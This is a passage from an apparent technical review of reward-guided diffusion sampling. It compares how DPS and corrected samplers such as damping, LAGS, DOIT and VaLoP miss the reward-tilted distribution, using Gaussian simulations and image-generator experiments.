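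The 100% figures for spike-and-slab jumps probably have a different cause. True signals contain jumps of exactly zero, and the posterior assigns positive probability to these. DPS and DiffPIR build their samples from averages, which turn exact zeros into small nonzero jumps. Such a sample has a very low posterior density, so nearly every original signal has a higher one. This is a real failure, but it does not mean that the samples are too widely scattered.

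### The influence of the network and of tuning

Replacing the trained network with the ideal denoiser made little difference for Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t (three degrees of freedom) jumps. The average error gaps changed by at most 0.04 decibels, and the coverage of DPS and DiffPIR stayed at or near zero. A better network would therefore not have corrected the spread of the samples in these problems.

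With Cauchy jumps, the ideal denoiser sometimes made the results worse. The DPS gap grew by 6.6 decibels for deblurring and 3.4 for filling in missing values, and the DiffPIR gap grew by 13.6 for deblurring. Zach and colleagues had tuned each method with the network and did not retune it for the ideal denoiser. Adjusting two DiffPIR settings by hand reduced its gap by almost 10 decibels. For filling in missing values, the ideal denoiser reduced the DPnP gap by 10.5 decibels, to about 0.4, so most of DPnP's original error there came from the network.

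The tuning also limits what we can conclude from the coverage figures. Zach and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest error in the averaged samples, which doesn't measure spread. Another DPS step size might give a slightly worse average and much better coverage. But in the Gaussian example no constant guidance strength gets both the mean and the variance right, so tuning for coverage would probably make the average less accurate. DPnP might improve with a longer run, since the benchmark ran it for only 40 rounds and its schedule trades accuracy for speed.

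### Distances between Gaussians

For Gaussian data, the comparison does not need samples. Pierret and Galerne's deblurring test relies on the fact that the target and the guided distribution are then both Gaussian. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with means m_1 and m_2 and standard deviations s_1 and s_2 is

√((m_1 − m_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)²).

The table applies this formula to the worked example, with the reward peaking at a = 3, to show how the bias depends on temperature. The last column gives the distance guidance was supposed to cover.

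| β | Distance from stochastic DPS to target | Distance from base distribution to target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| 1/4 | 0.55 | 2.46 |

At β = 10, about 5% of the distance remains after DPS, compared with about a quarter at the two lower temperatures. Most of the remaining distance comes from error in the mean, so a Wasserstein distance can look moderate even when the spread is badly wrong. With d independent copies of the problem, every distance in the table grows by a factor of √d and the proportions stay the same, but coverage falls towards zero as the number of dimensions increases.

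The scale of the data also matters. Dandapanthula and Boffi simulated one-sample guidance and the greedy flow-map guidance of Huang and colleagues on two Gaussian base distributions, with the reward −‖x − a‖². With base variance 0.5 and β = 1, the target variance is 0.25. The formulas give 0.18 for one-sample guidance and 0.006 for greedy guidance, so one-sample guidance is closer. With base variance 16 and β = 10, the target variance is 3.8, and greedy guidance is closer, at 1.3 compared with 0.65 for one-sample guidance. The simulated samples showed the same reversal. A ranking of methods on one toy problem may therefore not hold on another that differs only in scale and temperature.

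### A mixture of three Gaussians

Kim tests several guidance methods on a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane, whose components hold 58%, 32% and 10% of the probability. The reward is a nonlinear function that favours one of the three, and β is about 1.5. Because the base distribution has a simple formula, Kim can compute the exact gradient of the expected reward at any noisy state and compare its direction with that of DPS guidance.

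The two directions differ more at higher noise, as the covariance formula predicts. The final DPS samples also clustered too tightly around the centre of the rewarded mode.

The design favored DPS in two ways. First, DPS started at noise level 0.9 from the correct distribution of noisy states, which spared it the errors of the earliest steps. So did every other sampler except adjoint guidance flow, a trained method with its own sampling procedure. Second, Kim tried guidance strengths from half to three times the theoretical value and showed DPS at its best setting. Strengths up to 16 times the theoretical value brought its samples no closer to the target. Tuning DPS against the known target, which is impossible with a real image generator, therefore did not remove the contraction.

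Kim's measure of alignment leaves out two kinds of error. It compares DPS with the gradient of the expected reward, not of the soft value, so it misses the variance term. It also ignores the length of the guidance vector, which causes all the error in the worked Gaussian example, where the direction is always correct.

The same test included a value network trained on the wrong data. In its training set, Kim moved the rewarded mode and reduced its probability to 3%. The network's gradient was least accurate at the highest noise, when a sample settles on a mode, and too few samples ended up in the rewarded mode.

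### The checkerboard

Dandapanthula and Boffi used a base distribution that is uniform over 18 separate squares of a checkerboard, with a reward r(x) shaped like a smooth hill of height 1, and set β = 0.1. They drew reference samples by rejection sampling, which picks a random point on the squares and accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − 1)/β). This probability is 1 at the top of the hill. They then trained a small network on the checkerboard and drew 5,000 samples with each method.

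The table reports the total variance, which is the sum of the variances along the two axes.

| Method | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Reward-tilted distribution | 0.457 |
| Guidance with 1 posterior sample | 1.930 |
| Guidance with 8 posterior samples | 1.397 |

Here guidance produced too much spread, about four times the correct variance with one sample and three times with eight, probably because of the gaps between the squares. The reward gradient can push a sample to the edge of its square, but to get closer to the hilltop the sample would have to cross a gap where the base distribution has no probability, and late in generation the score prevents this. The exact guidance term would have steered more samples towards the right squares earlier, while their noisy states could still lead to several different squares.

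Using eight samples instead of one removed only about a third of the excess variance and took roughly eight times as much computation. The test did not include DPS itself, which would score blends of several squares at high noise.

### Bias from a finite number of samples

Takakura and colleagues compare two estimators of the exact guidance term at a single noisy state, using a one-dimensional Gaussian and the linear reward r(x) = x. Both estimators use k posterior samples. The plug-in estimator differentiates the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. The REINFORCE estimator weights each sample by exp(r/β) and computes the difference between the weighted average and the denoised mean. It needs no reward gradient, so it is useful when the reward is not differentiable. In this example, the plug-in estimator was unbiased, while REINFORCE had a large bias.

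A short calculation explains both results. With a linear reward and a Gaussian posterior, every sample has the same reward gradient with respect to x_t, so the weights in the plug-in estimator cancel and even one sample gives the exact answer. REINFORCE depends on the samples' values. With k = 1, the weighted average is the sample itself, whose expected difference from the denoised mean is zero, so the estimator provides no guidance on average.

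Adding samples improves the guidance slowly, because the weighted average cannot lie beyond the most extreme sample. Suppose exact guidance would move the denoised mean by three posterior standard deviations. The largest of 10 Gaussian draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so 10 samples can produce at most 51% of that shift on average. With 100 samples, the limit is 84%.

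How well an estimator performs in these simulations depends on the reward. The plug-in estimator is exact for a linear reward, but its guidance is far too strong for the quadratic rewards of Dandapanthula and Boffi. Takakura and colleagues propose steepest guidance, which instead follows the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient can be estimated without bias from any number of samples. It equals the exact guidance term in this Gaussian example, but not for most rewards.

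### Comparing the simulations

The most consistent failure is that samples spread too little within a mode. This happens for most kinds of jump in the 64-dimensional benchmark, in Kim's mixture, and in several Gaussian mixtures with tilted, unequal or off-centre components that Dandapanthula and Boffi tried. These mixture tests used only 200 samples each and are mainly visual, so they are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

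Errors in the share of samples in each mode are less consistent. In the example of Porteous and colleagues, DPS sent 99% of samples to one of two equally likely modes, while guidance on the checkerboard left too many samples in distant squares. Total variance combines these errors with errors in the width of each mode, because it is the sum of the variance within modes and the variance between them. Even when every mode is too narrow, the total variance is too small if all samples are in one mode and too large if too many remain in low-reward modes. The checkerboard table doesn't report the two errors separately, as a useful test must.

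These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of temperature, because the benchmark uses one noise level for each problem, and the checkerboard and Kim's mixture each use a single β. The claim that bias grows with the strength of the tilt rests mainly on the formulas, which the Gaussian simulations confirm.

It is harder to judge how well these results apply to images. Zach and colleagues argue that Gaussian mixtures can make a sampler look better than it is, because their tails are light, whereas image statistics and financial returns have extreme values more often. Their results support this concern, since DPS was near the best possible average for Gaussian jumps but far from it for spike-and-slab and Cauchy jumps. However, their signals have nothing like the distinct kinds of object that an image model can produce, and every reward in their benchmark is the log likelihood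 of a linear measurement. The mixtures and the checkerboard have distinct regions but only two dimensions. None of these simulations uses a reward network trained on human preferences.

For inverse problems, there is some evidence that the lack of spread also occurs with real images. Zach and colleagues cite a coverage test by Thong, Mbakam and Pereyra, who found that reconstruction methods based on diffusion models often understate their uncertainty. That test had to use a collection of images in place of a known base distribution, so it cannot separate guidance error from model error.

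## Experiments on large image generators

Experiments on real image generators have the variety and learned rewards that the simulations lack, but they have no correct samples to compare with. Rejection sampling could produce such samples in principle, but it would be slow. If β is 0.1 and typical images score 1 below the best, it would accept about one typical image in 22,000. FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, took 7 to 15 seconds per unguided image on the hardware Dandapanthula and Boffi used, so each accepted image would take two to four days of computing.

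Researchers use indirect measures to judge how closely guided samples match the reward-tilted distribution. A second reward network that played no part in the guidance can expose images that exploit quirks of the first, but a drop in the second score does not prove bias, because the target may also score lower on it. Low diversity is informative in an inverse problem, where the measurement noise fixes the target, but less so with a preference reward, because a small β makes the target itself narrow. FID compares samples with reference photographs that do not follow the reward-tilted distribution, so a perfect sampler could have a poor FID. The reward gained from a single guided step tests the direction of guidance at one noise level, but not how errors add up over a whole run.

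The guided reward itself offers a firmer test. Differentiating the target's average reward with respect to 1/β gives

d E_π[r] / d(1/β) = Var_π[r],

which is never negative. The average therefore starts at the base model's value and rises as the tilt gets stronger. If guided images score lower than unguided ones on the very reward that guided them, the sampler has missed the target at every temperature.

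### DPS compared with trained conditional models

Xu and colleagues tested DPS on super-resolution, where a trained model can serve as a rough reference. They shrank 512×512 ImageNet photographs by a factor of eight and used DPS to restore them. They compared DPS with StableSR, a version of Stable Diffusion trained for this task. StableSR learns the conditional score directly, so its score should resemble the one exact guidance would produce.

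In most settings, the DPS score was much farther from StableSR's score than the unguided score was, even though the unguided score ignores the measurement. DPS was slightly closer only at high noise with the lowest strength, ζ = 0.05. To check that StableSR was not an outlier, Xu and colleagues trained a ControlNet, a separate add-on network that conditions Stable Diffusion on an image. Its score was much closer to StableSR's than the unguided score was.

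They also averaged each score over 1,000 draws of starting noise. With exact guidance, this average should be close to zero, because a true score averages to zero over its own distribution and the guidance adds almost nothing at this point, when the noise carries no information about the final image. The table shows the size of this average and two measures of image quality, LPIPS and FID, for which lower values are better. LPIPS estimates how different a restoration looks from the original photograph.

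| Method | LPIPS | FID | Size of average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS, ζ = 0.05 | 0.78 | 131.0 | 0.41 |
| DPS, ζ = 0.3 | 0.73 | 150.5 | 0.51 |
| DPS, ζ = 1.2 | 0.61 | 133.0 | 1.47 |
| DPS, ζ = 4.8 | 0.41 | 58.5 | 5.86 |
| ControlNet | 0.47 | 67.4 | – |
| StableSR | 0.29 | 29.1 | 0.39 |
| Unguided | – | – | 0.40 |

DPS restored images well only at ζ = 4.8, where its average score was almost 15 times that of the unguided model. Part of this excess comes from the chosen strength rather than from scoring the denoised mean, since the average quadruples between ζ = 1.2 and ζ = 4.8, just as ζ does. At a weaker setting, DPS would pass the test but would hardly use the measurement.

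ControlNet's results show that image quality is a poor guide to bias. ControlNet's score was far closer to StableSR's than DPS's was, but DPS produced better images on both measures. StableSR is also not an exact reference, since its training may have changed the base distribution as well as conditioning it on the measurement. That change is unlikely to explain why the DPS guidance term made the score worse than using no guidance.

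Xu and colleagues then drew 50 restorations of the same image from each method. The average standard deviation of a pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR. The StableSR figure is doubtful because the paper gives the same number, 0.3939, as StableSR's average score, so one of the two may be a copying error. A standard deviation of 0.394 would also be implausibly large for pixel values between 0 and 1, where the maximum is 0.5. The sample images do show more variety from StableSR, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

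Xu and colleagues argue from these results that DPS behaves more like a search for a single likely image than like a sampler, with each step looking for the most probable next state given the current state and the measurement. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a search for the maximum would return the same image every time, whereas DPS adds fresh noise at every step and its restorations still vary. The Gaussian calculations suggest a milder explanation, that diversity is low because DPS treats the measurement as more precise than it is.

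They also built a version that explicitly maximises the posterior, using several gradient steps at each noise level, and it restored images better than DPS. This shows that optimisation does well on the usual quality measures, but it doesn't show that DPS itself finds a maximum.

### Rewards that rise while the image stays wrong

When the reward is a neural network, its gradient may point towards a faint pattern that changes the network's output but not what a person sees. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen and colleagues call these adversarial gradients ("misaligned gradients" in the published version). They used ResNet-50, a classifier trained on clean photographs, to guide an ImageNet model towards the class "indigo bird", and recorded the classifier's loss at each step. The loss reached low values even in a run that failed to produce the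 bird.

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues left out the diffusion model and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background. The accumulated changes looked like the requested bird when the classifier had been trained on noisy images, but were unrecognisable with ResNet-50. When they averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten random shifts, crops and colour changes, the bird's shape and colour began to appear.

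Their explanation is that noise smooths a classifier. If a loss never exceeds C in absolute value, averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a function with slope at most C√(2/π)/σ. For C = 1, this limit rises from 1.6 at σ = 0.5 to 80 at σ = 0.01. A classifier trained on very noisy images therefore cannot respond sharply to a faint pattern, while one trained on clean images has no such limit.

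Adversarial gradients are usually a fault of both the reward and the sampler. The reward network has to be inaccurate on unusual images, and the guidance rule has to evaluate it on those images. Exact guidance averages only over clean images that the model could produce, so at a moderate temperature β it would not steer towards a speckle pattern that the model practically never generates. At a very small β this protection fails, because a high enough exp(r/β) outweighs even a tiny base probability.

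In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in text-to-image models guided by PickScore, a network that predicts which images people prefer. Weak guidance made no visible difference and strong guidance produced artifacts, whether they scored the denoised mean or differentiated through complete samples. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, but their illustration uses a single prompt, a cockatoo in sunglasses, and too strong a tilt could produce similar artifacts.

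To measure the problem, Lee and Lee used one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. They guided generators towards 143 bird species and used FID to compare the results with real photographs of each species. Two generators produced the requested species equally often, about 26.6% of the time, but their FIDs were 32.9 and 38.1, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. Lee and Lee also surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found only two that reported any measure able to detect such a difference.

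The better generator predicts the clean image, while the other predicts the noise. They also differ in size and in whether they work on pixels or on a compressed representation. A small experiment removed these other differences by using identical networks to generate points on two lines in 512 dimensions. Under strong guidance, 93% of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 0.5% when it predicted noise. The two types of prediction would be equivalent if the networks were perfect, so errors in the learned denoiser can also drive guided samples away from realistic ones.

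### The TFG benchmark

The 2024 benchmark of Ye and colleagues covered 7 diffusion models, 16 tasks and 40 targets, and TFG improved performance by 8.5% on average.

The benchmark's label tasks give some evidence about bias, although these scores do not measure distance from the reward-tilted distribution. With the reward r/β = log p(y | x), the target consists of images of class y. If the classifier is confident about the images that the base model produces, almost all target samples have the requested label. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) reran these tasks, and in two comparisons TFG produced the requested label only 55.8% and 54.3% of the time. Guidance can therefore be too weak as well as too strong, as it was on the checkerboard.

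When there are few classes, rejection sampling could provide the missing reference. CIFAR-10, one of the two image datasets in the rerun, has ten classes, so if a model produces them equally often, about one unguided image in ten already has the right label.

### Guided images from FLUX.1

In 2026, Dandapanthula and Boffi tested one-sample guidance on FLUX.1 to see whether the failures they had proved for Gaussians and mixtures also appear in a large model. At each guided step, a fast auxiliary network drew a finished image from the denoising posterior, and the sampler followed the gradient of that image's reward. The tests don't cover DPS, which scores the blurry posterior mean instead.

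One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right of the image minus the average brightness outside it. The prompt asked for a welder, and guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder. A reward for blueness produced flat blue images without the artist or the candles that the prompt described, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur.

Guidance with ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, caused other failures. Guided pictures of a miner lacked the side-by-side scenes specified in the prompt, and guidance meant to make a dull market look vibrant mainly brightened its lamps. The brush was missing from a guided picture of an archaeologist, but some unguided images lacked it too, so guidance was not the only cause.

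These tests used four images per setting, which is enough to show that such failures happen but not how often. Dandapanthula and Boffi rescaled every reward gradient to length one before multiplying it by the guidance strength, and they guided only five of the 28 steps, so the tests do not correspond to a known temperature. Their guidance strength of 100 sets the length of each scaled gradient and does not mean β = 0.01.

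The prompt for the sign test described an American diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable, and the reward was its log odds of "Yes" against "No". The table gives the average probability of "Yes" over 20 images per method, and the average after keeping the best of 16.

| Method | Single image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
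| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.904 |
| Guided, 1 posterior sample | 0.626 | 0.901 |
| Guided, 8 posterior samples, half strength | 0.776 | 0.910 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi interpret this as a failure to choose between modes, meaning images with the right text and images with the wrong text. That alone would have left the score at 0.781. One-sample guidance lowered it by 0.155, slightly more than the combined uncertainty of 0.13 (two standard errors), so it probably also damaged signs that would otherwise have been readable. The paper also calls the result reward hacking, although the reward fell. Guidance with eight posterior samples did no harm, but it also used half the strength, so we can't tell which change helped.

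### Single steps and complete images in Stable Diffusion 3.5

In the single-step test described earlier, Kim found that a DPS step raised the preference score HPSv2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The test used 14 prompts and moved each noisy state by 2% of its length.

Such a decline can occur even when the guidance step has no error. With a standard Gaussian base distribution and a linear reward, DPS is exact, and a step of fixed length changes the expected reward in proportion to a_t/(a_t² + σ_t²). With a_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, this factor is 1.21 at t = 0.3 and 0.52 at t = 0.7, so an exact step gains less than half as much at the higher noise level. StitchVM, the value network that never scores the denoised mean, showed a similar decline in Kim's test. The measurement shows that early DPS steps in this model achieve little, but not how much of the shortfall comes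 from the approximation.

Kim also generated complete images for 200 prompts with three random seeds and scored them with networks not used for guidance. A separate test, GenEval, checks whether the objects described in a prompt appear as requested. The table shows how DPS changed the scores, with the unguided value first.

| Guiding reward | Generator | Guiding reward's score | ImageReward | GenEval |
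|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | SD3.5 Medium | 0.286 → 0.361 | 0.99 → 1.13 | 0.694 → 0.711 |
| HPSv2 | SD3.5 Large | 0.294 → 0.349 | 1.07 → 1.11 | 0.721 → 0.715 |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.1 | 0.298 → 0.320 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 0.660 → 0.633 |
| CLIP | SD3.5 Medium | 28.8 → 34.3 | 0.99 → 0.62 | 0.694 → 0.633 |
| CLIP | SD3.5 Large | 28.6 → 32.1 | 1.07 → 0.98 | 0.721 → 0.713 |
| CLIP | FLUX.1 | 27.7 → 29.3 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 0.660 → 0.637 |

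DPS raised the guiding reward every time, but its effect on the other scores depended on the reward and the generator. With CLIP as the reward, DPS raised the CLIP score but lowered the GenEval score on all three generators, even though both scores test how well an image matches its text.

### Sampling bias, flawed rewards and low temperatures

A high-reward image can be bad because the sampler misses the reward-tilted distribution, because the reward network overrates bad images, or because β is so low that the target distribution itself consists of strange images. An exact sampler would fix only the first problem. Most of the experiments above do not show which cause was responsible, but a few can rule out some of them.

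The sign test is the clearest case of a sampling error. Neither a flawed reward nor a low β can explain the drop in average reward from 0.781 to 0.626, because the target's average reward can't be lower than the base model's. The error must come from the sampling, though coarse steps or errors in the learned networks may have contributed along with the guidance approximation. The test used only one prompt and 20 images per method.

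Varying the guidance strength provides a similar test. When Kim guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 with StitchVM at strengths of 200, 400 and 800, the average HPSv2 score rose from 0.402 to 0.417 and then stopped rising, while ImageReward fell from 1.45 to 1.27. Another guidance method reached 0.437 with the same generator, so 0.417 was not the generator's limit. Under the reward-tilted distribution, the average would have kept rising towards the highest available reward as β fell, so the plateau is a sampling failure. StitchVM is a trained network, but the same test would work for DPS.

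The welder test rules out a flawed reward network, because the reward is a simple brightness formula. It does not rule out a low temperature. The formula takes no account of the welder, so only the base distribution keeps one in the picture, and at β = 0.01 a gain of 0.1 in brightness would multiply an image's probability by 22,000. The odds between pictures without and with a welder are

(base odds) × exp(reward difference/β).

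If pictures with a welder are more common in the base distribution and can score at least as high, the target distribution gives them more probability at every temperature. A corrected version of the guidance produced bright images that kept the welder at the same nominal strength. If those images scored about as high as the ones without a welder, sampling bias is the more likely explanation.

A second scorer cannot separate the causes by itself, but its results are easier to interpret alongside scores for unguided images. For any other score h, the derivative of the target's average E_π[h] with respect to 1/β is Cov_π(h, r). If two scores tend to rise together among unguided images for the same prompt, a weak tilt towards one should therefore raise the other. If guidance lowers the other score instead, that suggests a problem with the sampler. For CLIP and GenEval, one would check whether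 unguided images with higher CLIP scores pass GenEval more often. The test is inconclusive under a strong tilt, because the relation between the scores can reverse among the highest-scoring images.

The reward should be tested separately from guidance, by generating many unguided images and inspecting those with the highest scores. If those images are bad, the reward is at fault. A reward that passes this test may still be unsafe to differentiate, since guidance may produce images that the base model never would.

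### When the bias may not matter

Someone who wants one good image does not need a faithful sample from π. In Kim's experiments, guiding Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 raised the guiding reward and all five other measures, including PickScore, CLIP and GenEval. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward were all trained on human preferences and may share errors, so GenEval's small rise from 0.694 to 0.711 is more independent evidence of improvement. Guiding FLUX.1 with the same reward lowered all five other measures, so users have to check whether guidance helps for each generator and reward.

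In robot control, success can be measured without a reward network. Kim used a critic, which estimates how well a movement will turn out, to guide robot policies that generate movements by denoising. In the simulated LIBERO tasks, differentiating the critic at the denoised movement, as DPS would, raised the average success rate from 61.4% to 65.3%, with gains of about four percentage points in each of the three groups of tasks. In a second simulator, RoboCasa, success rose from 44.6% to 45.7%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance with 50 attempts at each of 18 tasks.

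A robot carries out one movement at a time, so it matters little if the guided movements vary less than the target distribution. But if a doctor uses several restored versions of a medical scan to judge which details are certain, too little variation among them would make an invented detail look reliable, however sharp each image was.

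## Trials of corrected samplers

A corrected sampler can be used to study the bias by removing one approximation from DPS. If the samples change, that approximation mattered. Most people build these samplers to get higher rewards rather than to diagnose the bias, so their tests often change several things at once or measure only the reward. The results still help separate causes that are hard to tell apart in ordinary image experiments.

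### Accounting for the posterior covariance

For a linear measurement y = Ax + noise with noise variance s², and a Gaussian denoising posterior with covariance C_t, exact guidance shifts the denoised mean by

C_t Aᵀ (s²I + A C_t Aᵀ)⁻¹ (y − A x̂_0).

DPS leaves out the term A C_t Aᵀ. Restoring it in full would require a matrix with tens of billions of entries for a small colour photograph. ΠGDM therefore replaces C_t with a multiple of the identity, which takes about as much computation as DPS. STSL (second-order Tweedie sampler from surrogate loss) uses only the trace of the second-order term. ΠGDM's larger error in Pierret and Galerne's deblurring test showed that a crude approximation of the covariance doesn't guarantee better samples.

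The reward damping schedule of Dandapanthula and Boffi reduces the covariance to a single number. For the reward −‖x − a‖², they replace the strength 1/β with 1/(β + 2v_t), where

v_t = cσ_t²/(σ_t² + c a_t²)

is the posterior variance when the base distribution is a Gaussian with variance c in every direction. Damping needs no training and no extra computation. Since nobody knows a suitable c for an image model, they treat it as a setting to tune.

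How much does a wrong c matter? The table shows the effect in the worked Gaussian example, where the true base variance is 1, with β = 1/4 and a deterministic sampler. (That example uses half the reward above, so the strength becomes 1/(β + v_t).)

| Assumed variance c | Mean (target 0.80a) | Variance (target 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no damping) | 1.28a | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.95a | 0.14 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80a | 0.20 |
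| 2 | 0.68a | 0.25 |

A guess for c that is off by a factor of two still recovers most of the lost variance. Image models are harder because their samples vary far more in some directions than in others, so no single c suits every direction. The formula also assumes a quadratic reward. With a linear reward and a Gaussian base distribution, DPS is already exact, and damping would make the guidance too weak.

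Damping doesn't solve the problem of choosing between modes either. If all cats are at −1 and all dogs are at +1, the posterior variance at the noisy state halfway between them is 1. With the reward −(x − 1)²/2 and β = 1, exact guidance shifts the denoised mean by 0.76, DPS shifts it by 1, and the covariance-aware formula shifts it by only 0.5. At β = 0.1, the three shifts are 1.00, 10 and 0.91. The correction prevents the large overshoot, but its shift is still inaccurate because it treats two separate modes as one broad Gaussian.

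In Dandapanthula and Boffi's experiments on Gaussian mixtures, damping restored the width of the modes better than eight posterior samples did, with an eighth of the computation. On FLUX.1, damping kept the welder that ordinary guidance had removed, as well as the fox's orange fur and the miner's split scene. These are example images, and damping also lowers the total amount of guidance. Showing that the schedule itself helped would require a comparison with undamped guidance, weakened to reach the same reward. On the neon sign task, damping raised the reward slightly, far less than best-of-n did.

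### A cheaper gradient and a fixed schedule

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*, make two changes to DPS in a method called LAGS. The first concerns the backward pass through the denoiser, which multiplies the reward gradient g by a matrix of second derivatives of log p_t. LAGS instead evaluates the score S a second time at a slightly shifted point, and uses

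(S(x_t + εg) − S(x_t))/ε

for a small ε. With an exact score, this gives almost the same guidance term as DPS, so it saves computation without removing bias. The second change multiplies the term by

τ_t = 1/(1 + cσ_t⁴/a_t⁴),

where c is a tunable constant, unrelated to the variance above, and equals 10 in all their experiments. When signal and noise have equal variance weights (a_t² = σ_t²), τ_t is only 9%. When a_t² = 0.9, it is 89%. The reasoning behind the schedule is that the error bound for the DPS term grows with the posterior variance, so early guidance deserves less trust.

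The worked Gaussian example shows how this schedule changes the distribution, since the finite difference is exact there. With a stochastic sampler at β = 1/4, the samples have mean 0.66a and variance 0.21, against a target of 0.8a and 0.2. DPS gives 0.98a and 0.125. At β = 1, however, the schedule does worse than DPS, with mean 0.24a and variance 0.65 against a target of 0.5a and 0.5. The formula for τ_t does not contain β, so one value of c cannot suit both temperatures.

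In a test with a known target, the base distribution was a mixture of 25 Gaussians in the plane, and the reward favoured points along a heart-shaped curve. LAGS had a smaller Wasserstein distance to the target than DPS, FreeDoM or DAS, a method that combines guidance with the particle reweighting described below. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger text-to-image model, LAGS reached the highest PickScore in 16% less time than DPS and about a fifth of the time of DAS. Its score on BRISQUE, an image quality measure for which lower is better, was 26.4, compared with 24.5 for DPS and 21.5 without guidance. These differences are small compared with the variation between images.

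The finite difference relies on the matrix of second derivatives being symmetric. Kim found that classifier-free guidance makes the corresponding matrix in Stable Diffusion 3.5 strongly asymmetric. When Kim tested this kind of shortcut in a different guidance method, replacing the backward pass with a forward difference lowered the HPSv2 score from 0.382 to 0.368. The finite difference saves computation, but it may therefore be less accurate in generators that use classifier-free guidance.

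### Scoring realistic samples

Guidance can score clean samples instead of the blurry denoised mean. The most direct way is to draw several samples from the denoising posterior, though in the Gaussian case increasing the number of samples from one to k moves the output by at most a constant times √(log k). The draws also take a lot of compute if each requires a simulation. Stochastic flow maps reduce the compute by jumping from a noisy state to a posterior sample in one or a few evaluations, but the map has to be trained first.

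Huang and colleagues replace the denoised mean with a deterministic flow map, which also needs training. With it, they match or exceed earlier methods on FLUX-scale models with as few as three network evaluations. They also prove that differentiating through an exact flow map removes any part of the reward gradient that points away from the set of realistic samples, which may help keep the images clean. However, their Gaussian formulas showed that replacing a blurry guess with a sharp one does not by itself prevent the loss of variety.

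Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, return to the exact formula and estimate it by simulation. Their method, DOIT, runs M unguided completions from x_t and uses

∇V_t/β ≈ Σ w_m ∇ log p(x_{t−1}^(m) | x_t),

where p(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the density of an unguided step and the weights w_m are proportional to exp(r(x_0^(m))/β) and add up to one. The gradient of each log density points toward the first step that this completion took, so the average favours first steps that led to high rewards. The formula needs no reward gradient and no training.

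As the number of completions M grows, the estimate converges to the exact term, and Zhu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the final distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the simulation part of the bound shrinks as M^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many completions, though the actual error may fall faster.

Full simulation is too slow for routine use, so the practical version of DOIT simulates only one step and then estimates the clean image with the score already computed at x_t. These estimates differ by only one step of noise and don't cover the posterior. For a smooth reward and small steps, the correction approaches ∇r(x̂_0)/(a_t β), the reward gradient at the denoised mean, without the posterior covariance that DPS includes.

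Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic reward. The average score was 6.37 without guidance, 6.73 with the one-step version, which took 1.7 seconds per image, and 6.71 with full simulation, which took 39.6 seconds. The two versions also had similar lowest and highest scores. The better estimate made no measurable difference to the reward in this setting, but Zhu and colleagues multiplied the correction by 6, so the target was not the tilt for the stated temperature in either version. Similar rewards also don't show that the samples were similar in other respects.

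On simulated locomotion tasks, the practical version averaged 87.6 points, compared with 82.1 for TFG. During sampling, a trained network supplied the reward by estimating how well a movement would turn out. The points measured the actual result, so the gain was not merely a higher score from that network.

*Stein Diffusion Guidance* is a training-free method that moves approximate posterior samples toward the true posterior before using them for guidance. It outperformed standard training-free methods on image tasks and on generating small molecules that bind to proteins.

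### Learned values and a lookahead step

A trained value network avoids both the blurry mean and the repeated simulation. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* shortens training by choosing where to join a denoiser to a reward network. The method fits a linear map between the layers in each of many pairs, keeps the pair that matches best, and fine-tunes the combined network, StitchVM, on unlabeled images. For the CLIP reward and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this took about 10 GPU-hours. Guidance then ran 3.7 times as fast as DPS with half the peak memory, because it did not need a backward pass through the whole denoiser and image decoder.

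StitchVM's errors from mismatched training images are largest at high noise. Kim's method, VaLoP, reduces them by consulting the network at a less noisy state. It takes one deterministic step from noise level t to s = 0.6t, computes the value gradient g_s there, and carries it back to x_t. On the flow matching schedule, the resulting guidance is

(s/t) g_s + (1 − s/t) D_tᵀ g_s,

where D_t is the derivative of the denoised mean with respect to x_t. Setting s = t gives ordinary StitchVM guidance. Setting s = 0, where the value is the reward itself, gives DPS. VaLoP requires no training beyond the value network. A variant, VaLoP-Fast, trains one more small network per generator to replace the backward pass.

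The table sets Kim's results for these methods beside those for DPS, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium guided by HPSv2 or by CLIP.

| Method | HPSv2 (guided by HPSv2) | GenEval (guided by HPSv2) | CLIP (guided by CLIP) | GenEval (guided by CLIP) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.286 | 0.694 | 28.8 | 0.694 | – |
| DPS | 0.361 | 0.711 | 34.3 | 0.633 | 54.5 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 0.647 | 34.4 | 0.625 | 17.8 |
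| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 36.0 | 0.725 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.702 | 35.0 | 0.722 | 15.4 |

The drop in GenEval under DPS must have come at least partly from how DPS used the CLIP reward, rather than from CLIP being a poor reward. In the CLIP columns, VaLoP raised the CLIP score more than DPS did, and it also raised GenEval.

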